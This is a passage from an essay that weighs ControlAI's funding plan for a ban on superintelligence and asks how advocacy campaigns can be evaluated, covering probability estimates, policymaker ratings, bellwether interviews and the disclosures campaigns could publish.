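If the plan has to clear all six barriers, a 10% chance overall requires an average chance of about 68% for each, given that it has cleared the earlier ones. At 50% each, the overall chance would be 1.6%. The barriers aren't equally hard, though. If the plan has an 80% chance of clearing each of the first five, it needs about a 31% chance on the last, that the major powers agree or are deterred, to reach 10% overall. Someone who thinks that chance is only 5% would get 1.6% overall.

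Critics objected that the plan gives no reason to choose 10% or 30% rather than 1% or 3%, and that its original title included a guess even though the plan was a request for money. They asked for a forecasting record, such as past annual reports whose predictions had come true. ControlAI replied that two of the plan's authors had guessed separately and each arrived at about 10% and 30%. One had first tried to estimate the chance by considering each barrier in turn, but worried that adding more barriers would lower the answer arbitrarily, and so settled on an intuitive figure. ControlAI also argued that any model of public opinion ultimately relies on guesswork, but it changed the title.

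A guess is a legitimate way to express confidence, and two similar guesses are slightly better than one. But the authors share a theory, an employer and most of their evidence, so their two guesses are close to a single piece of evidence. The plan also contains predictions that ControlAI could test, such as the growth in supporters and the claim that it can repeat its British results elsewhere. Publishing a record of those would give donors a reason to trust its judgement on the larger question.

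Several people who had talked to politicians found them more sensible about AI than expected. A critic pointed out that if this is true and governments still act as they do, the process that turns conversations into policy must be worse than we thought. Politicians may also reassure people with opposite views. For both reasons, a friendly briefing should not be treated as strong evidence that a policy will be enacted.

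Some critics also feared that warning governments about superintelligence would make them want to build it first, just as warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. ControlAI replied that those founders were entrepreneurs and researchers doing what such people usually do, whereas democratic decisions depend on many people and so favour caution. If the critics are right, more briefings could make a ban less likely, and counting supporters would not detect this effect.

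The plan also doesn't estimate the chance of a ban without the extra $50 million a year. If that chance is 4%, the money adds six percentage points, and donors should compare that gain with what the money could achieve elsewhere. Four years at this level would cost $200 million.

### Whether advocacy can be measured

ControlAI chooses goals that it can count. Miotti and colleagues write that their measures are clear enough for a new graduate to be told to "make it go up", without any danger of people fooling themselves about their progress. This removes one source of error, since everyone can agree on the number of signatures, but people can still fool themselves about whether those signatures make a law more likely.

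In Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared the American campaigns for health care reform and climate legislation, which both had years of preparation, large budgets and allies in business. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. The difference may have been mostly luck, so a funder who studied only the winning campaign could learn the wrong lessons.

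Teles and Schmitt warn against plans with interim goals such as a set number of co-sponsors. Real campaigns rarely follow the clear path to success that makes such a plan look like a safe investment. A small early victory can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or alert the opposition. The best advocates change course when circumstances change, and a funder who holds them to the original targets may punish them for it.

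"The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy" recommends that funders evaluate advocacy organisations on whether they understand politics well, adapt, keep good people and have the trust of those who matter. It also recommends that funders back a range of groups and strategies over a long period, expect most to fail, and judge the results of the portfolio as a whole. It compares the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who uses experience to combine information from unreliable sources.

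In Firetail's later interview, *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which success depends mostly on when the loaded chamber comes up. Preparation matters because a campaign has to be ready at that moment. He adds that he is not "a complete measurement nihilist" and supports measurement that helps an organisation improve.

His comparison fits ControlAI's draft bill quite well. A finished text could be very valuable if an AI disaster made ministers want a law within weeks, and worth little otherwise.

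A funder using this approach has no obvious way to tell a good judge from a confident one. Teles and Schmitt themselves acknowledge that groups competing for money may rate each other too harshly, that friends may be too generous and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, written by consultants who had worked with funders, adds the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that experts develop reliable intuition when they have a regular environment and long practice in it. Advocates, unlike chess players, rarely have both.

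### Structured alternatives

The consultants propose nine conditions for a successful campaign, including an open moment for change, a workable solution, an influential coalition and powerful champions inside government. Evaluators score each condition from 1 to 5. The first three scores give the likelihood that the proposal gets onto the agenda, the next five the likelihood that it becomes law, and the last the likelihood that officials carry it out. Multiplying the three likelihoods gives the chance of success. If the likelihoods were 80%, 30% and 70%, the chance of success would be about 17%. The chance of enactment, which excludes the likelihood that officials carry out the law, would be 24%.

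The method can also estimate a campaign's contribution, by scoring the conditions with and without it. The Western Energy Project, which wanted to limit oil shale leasing on public land, put the chance of success at about one in five without its campaign and one in two with it. While tracking the scores, it realised that its champions inside government lacked the authority to make the change, so it turned to officials who had that authority. An evaluator of ControlAI could find the same weakness, since most of its supporters are backbenchers and peers.

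Stanford Social Innovation Review acknowledges that these estimates generally have large margins of error. It advises users to compare them with what happened, but it describes individual cases without reporting how often campaigns rated at 50% succeeded overall. The method still has some value because it makes judgements consistent and open to challenge, even if they turn out to be wrong.

*Policymaker ratings* deal more directly with the faults of supporter counts. As Coffman and Reed, in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, explain, evaluators developed them because they thought bill and co-sponsor counts were inadequate. At least three to five advocates rate every member of a legislature on three scales:

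- *Support*, from 1 for no sign of it to 4 for a well-known champion who regularly leads on the issue.
- *Influence*, from 1 to 4, based on factors such as seniority, expertise, membership of the majority party and a place on the relevant committee.
- *Confidence* in the first two ratings, from 1 for a guess to 3 for direct or trusted knowledge.

A backbencher who occasionally speaks in favour might score 3 for support and 1 for influence. A committee chair who has been encouraging in private might score 2 for support and 4 for influence. If the evaluator multiplies the two scores, the chair counts for 8 and the backbencher for 3, even though only the backbencher has signed anything. Repeating the ratings each year shows whether influential people's support is changing.

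The raters are usually the campaign's own staff, who know the lawmakers best but also want good results. Coffman and Reed don't report a test of whether the ratings predicted votes. *Measuring Political Will*, by Stachowiak, Afflerback and Howlett, describes three uses of the method, each of which required modifying it. A campaign could test whether its own ratings predict votes by sealing them before a vote and comparing them with the result.

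*Tracking champions* uses only the top of the support scale. The evaluator follows the few lawmakers who lead on an issue and records what each has done. This takes little effort and outsiders can check it, but a cause with few champions is fragile. A campaign to protect land in Wyoming from drilling lost its main champion when a senator died in 2007. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, it found another and won in 2009. Champions also need power. Sobel has been an active champion but has been unable to get his bill a vote.

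Evaluators can use *bellwether interviews* to avoid relying on the campaign's allies. Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes how evaluators used them to follow a campaign for universal preschool in California. The interviewees are influential people who follow many areas of policy, and at least half have no special connection to the issue. They don't know the subject in advance. The interviewer asks which three issues are at the top of the policy agenda, and only later asks about the campaign's proposal and how likely it is to pass within five years.

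The evaluators interviewed 40 people in California in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. Coffman and Reed claim that such people's opinions have "substantial weight and predictive value", but they do not compare the predictions with later events. After the events of 2026, nearly every interviewee in Britain would probably mention AI, so the most informative answers would be about which law, if any, they expect.

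At least one study has partly tested how accurate insiders' opinions are. Brookings' *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy* (2013) surveyed people involved in education policy about advocacy groups' influence on a school choice law that Louisiana passed in 2012, and included a group that didn't exist. The ratings of this placebo show how much credit people give to a plausible name.

Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016) found that respondents could usually separate their own position on a bill from their view of a group's influence. They also rated groups on the winning side as more effective overall. Those groups may have been more effective, or respondents may have given them credit because they won. An evaluator using such ratings in a forecast should therefore collect them before the vote.

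The Walton Family Foundation, which funds education campaigns, defends firmer targets. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Marc Holley and two colleagues explain that each grantee must state who will achieve what, by when, by how much, and how success will be verified. Grantees can change a target only through a formal amendment. This answers part of Teles and Schmitt's complaint, because it lets a campaign adapt openly.

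But the foundation's main example measured the success of a report on teaching by its press coverage, its downloads, and a citation from the education secretary. These results are verifiable, but none of them is an enacted policy or shows that one is likely. Verifying that a campaign hit its target doesn't show whether hitting that target predicts enactment.

The best way to forecast a law is probably to combine the two schools. Teles and Schmitt are right that judgement is unavoidable, but nobody can know whose judgement to trust until their forecasts have been scored. The evaluator can ask people with good political judgement for a probability and a date, record their answers, and score them once the date has passed.

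### What a campaign should disclose

A campaign could make its report much more useful by publishing the following:

- *Denominators.* It should give the number of lawmakers it approached, met and asked to sign, separately for each legislature. ControlAI's total of 120 combines several legislatures.
- *Counting rules.* It should define a meeting, a supporter and a media mention, and say whether a meeting with an aide counts. ControlAI's published rule for declarations is a good example.
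- *Refusals.* By ControlAI's own figure, about half of the lawmakers it briefed did not go on to support its campaign. Their reasons, with names removed, would tell a forecaster more about the remaining obstacles than another list of supporters.
- *Withdrawals.* It should report how many supporters have left office, asked to come off the list, joined a government that opposes the policy or declined a stronger request.
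- *Overlaps.* It should identify which debates, amendments and bills came from people already in the supporter count.
- *Targets set in advance.* Each target needs a date, and the report should keep missed and amended targets next to the ones the campaign met.
- *A forecast.* The campaign should state the probability that a particular law will be in force by a particular date, both with and without the funding it is asking for, and leave the old forecasts online.
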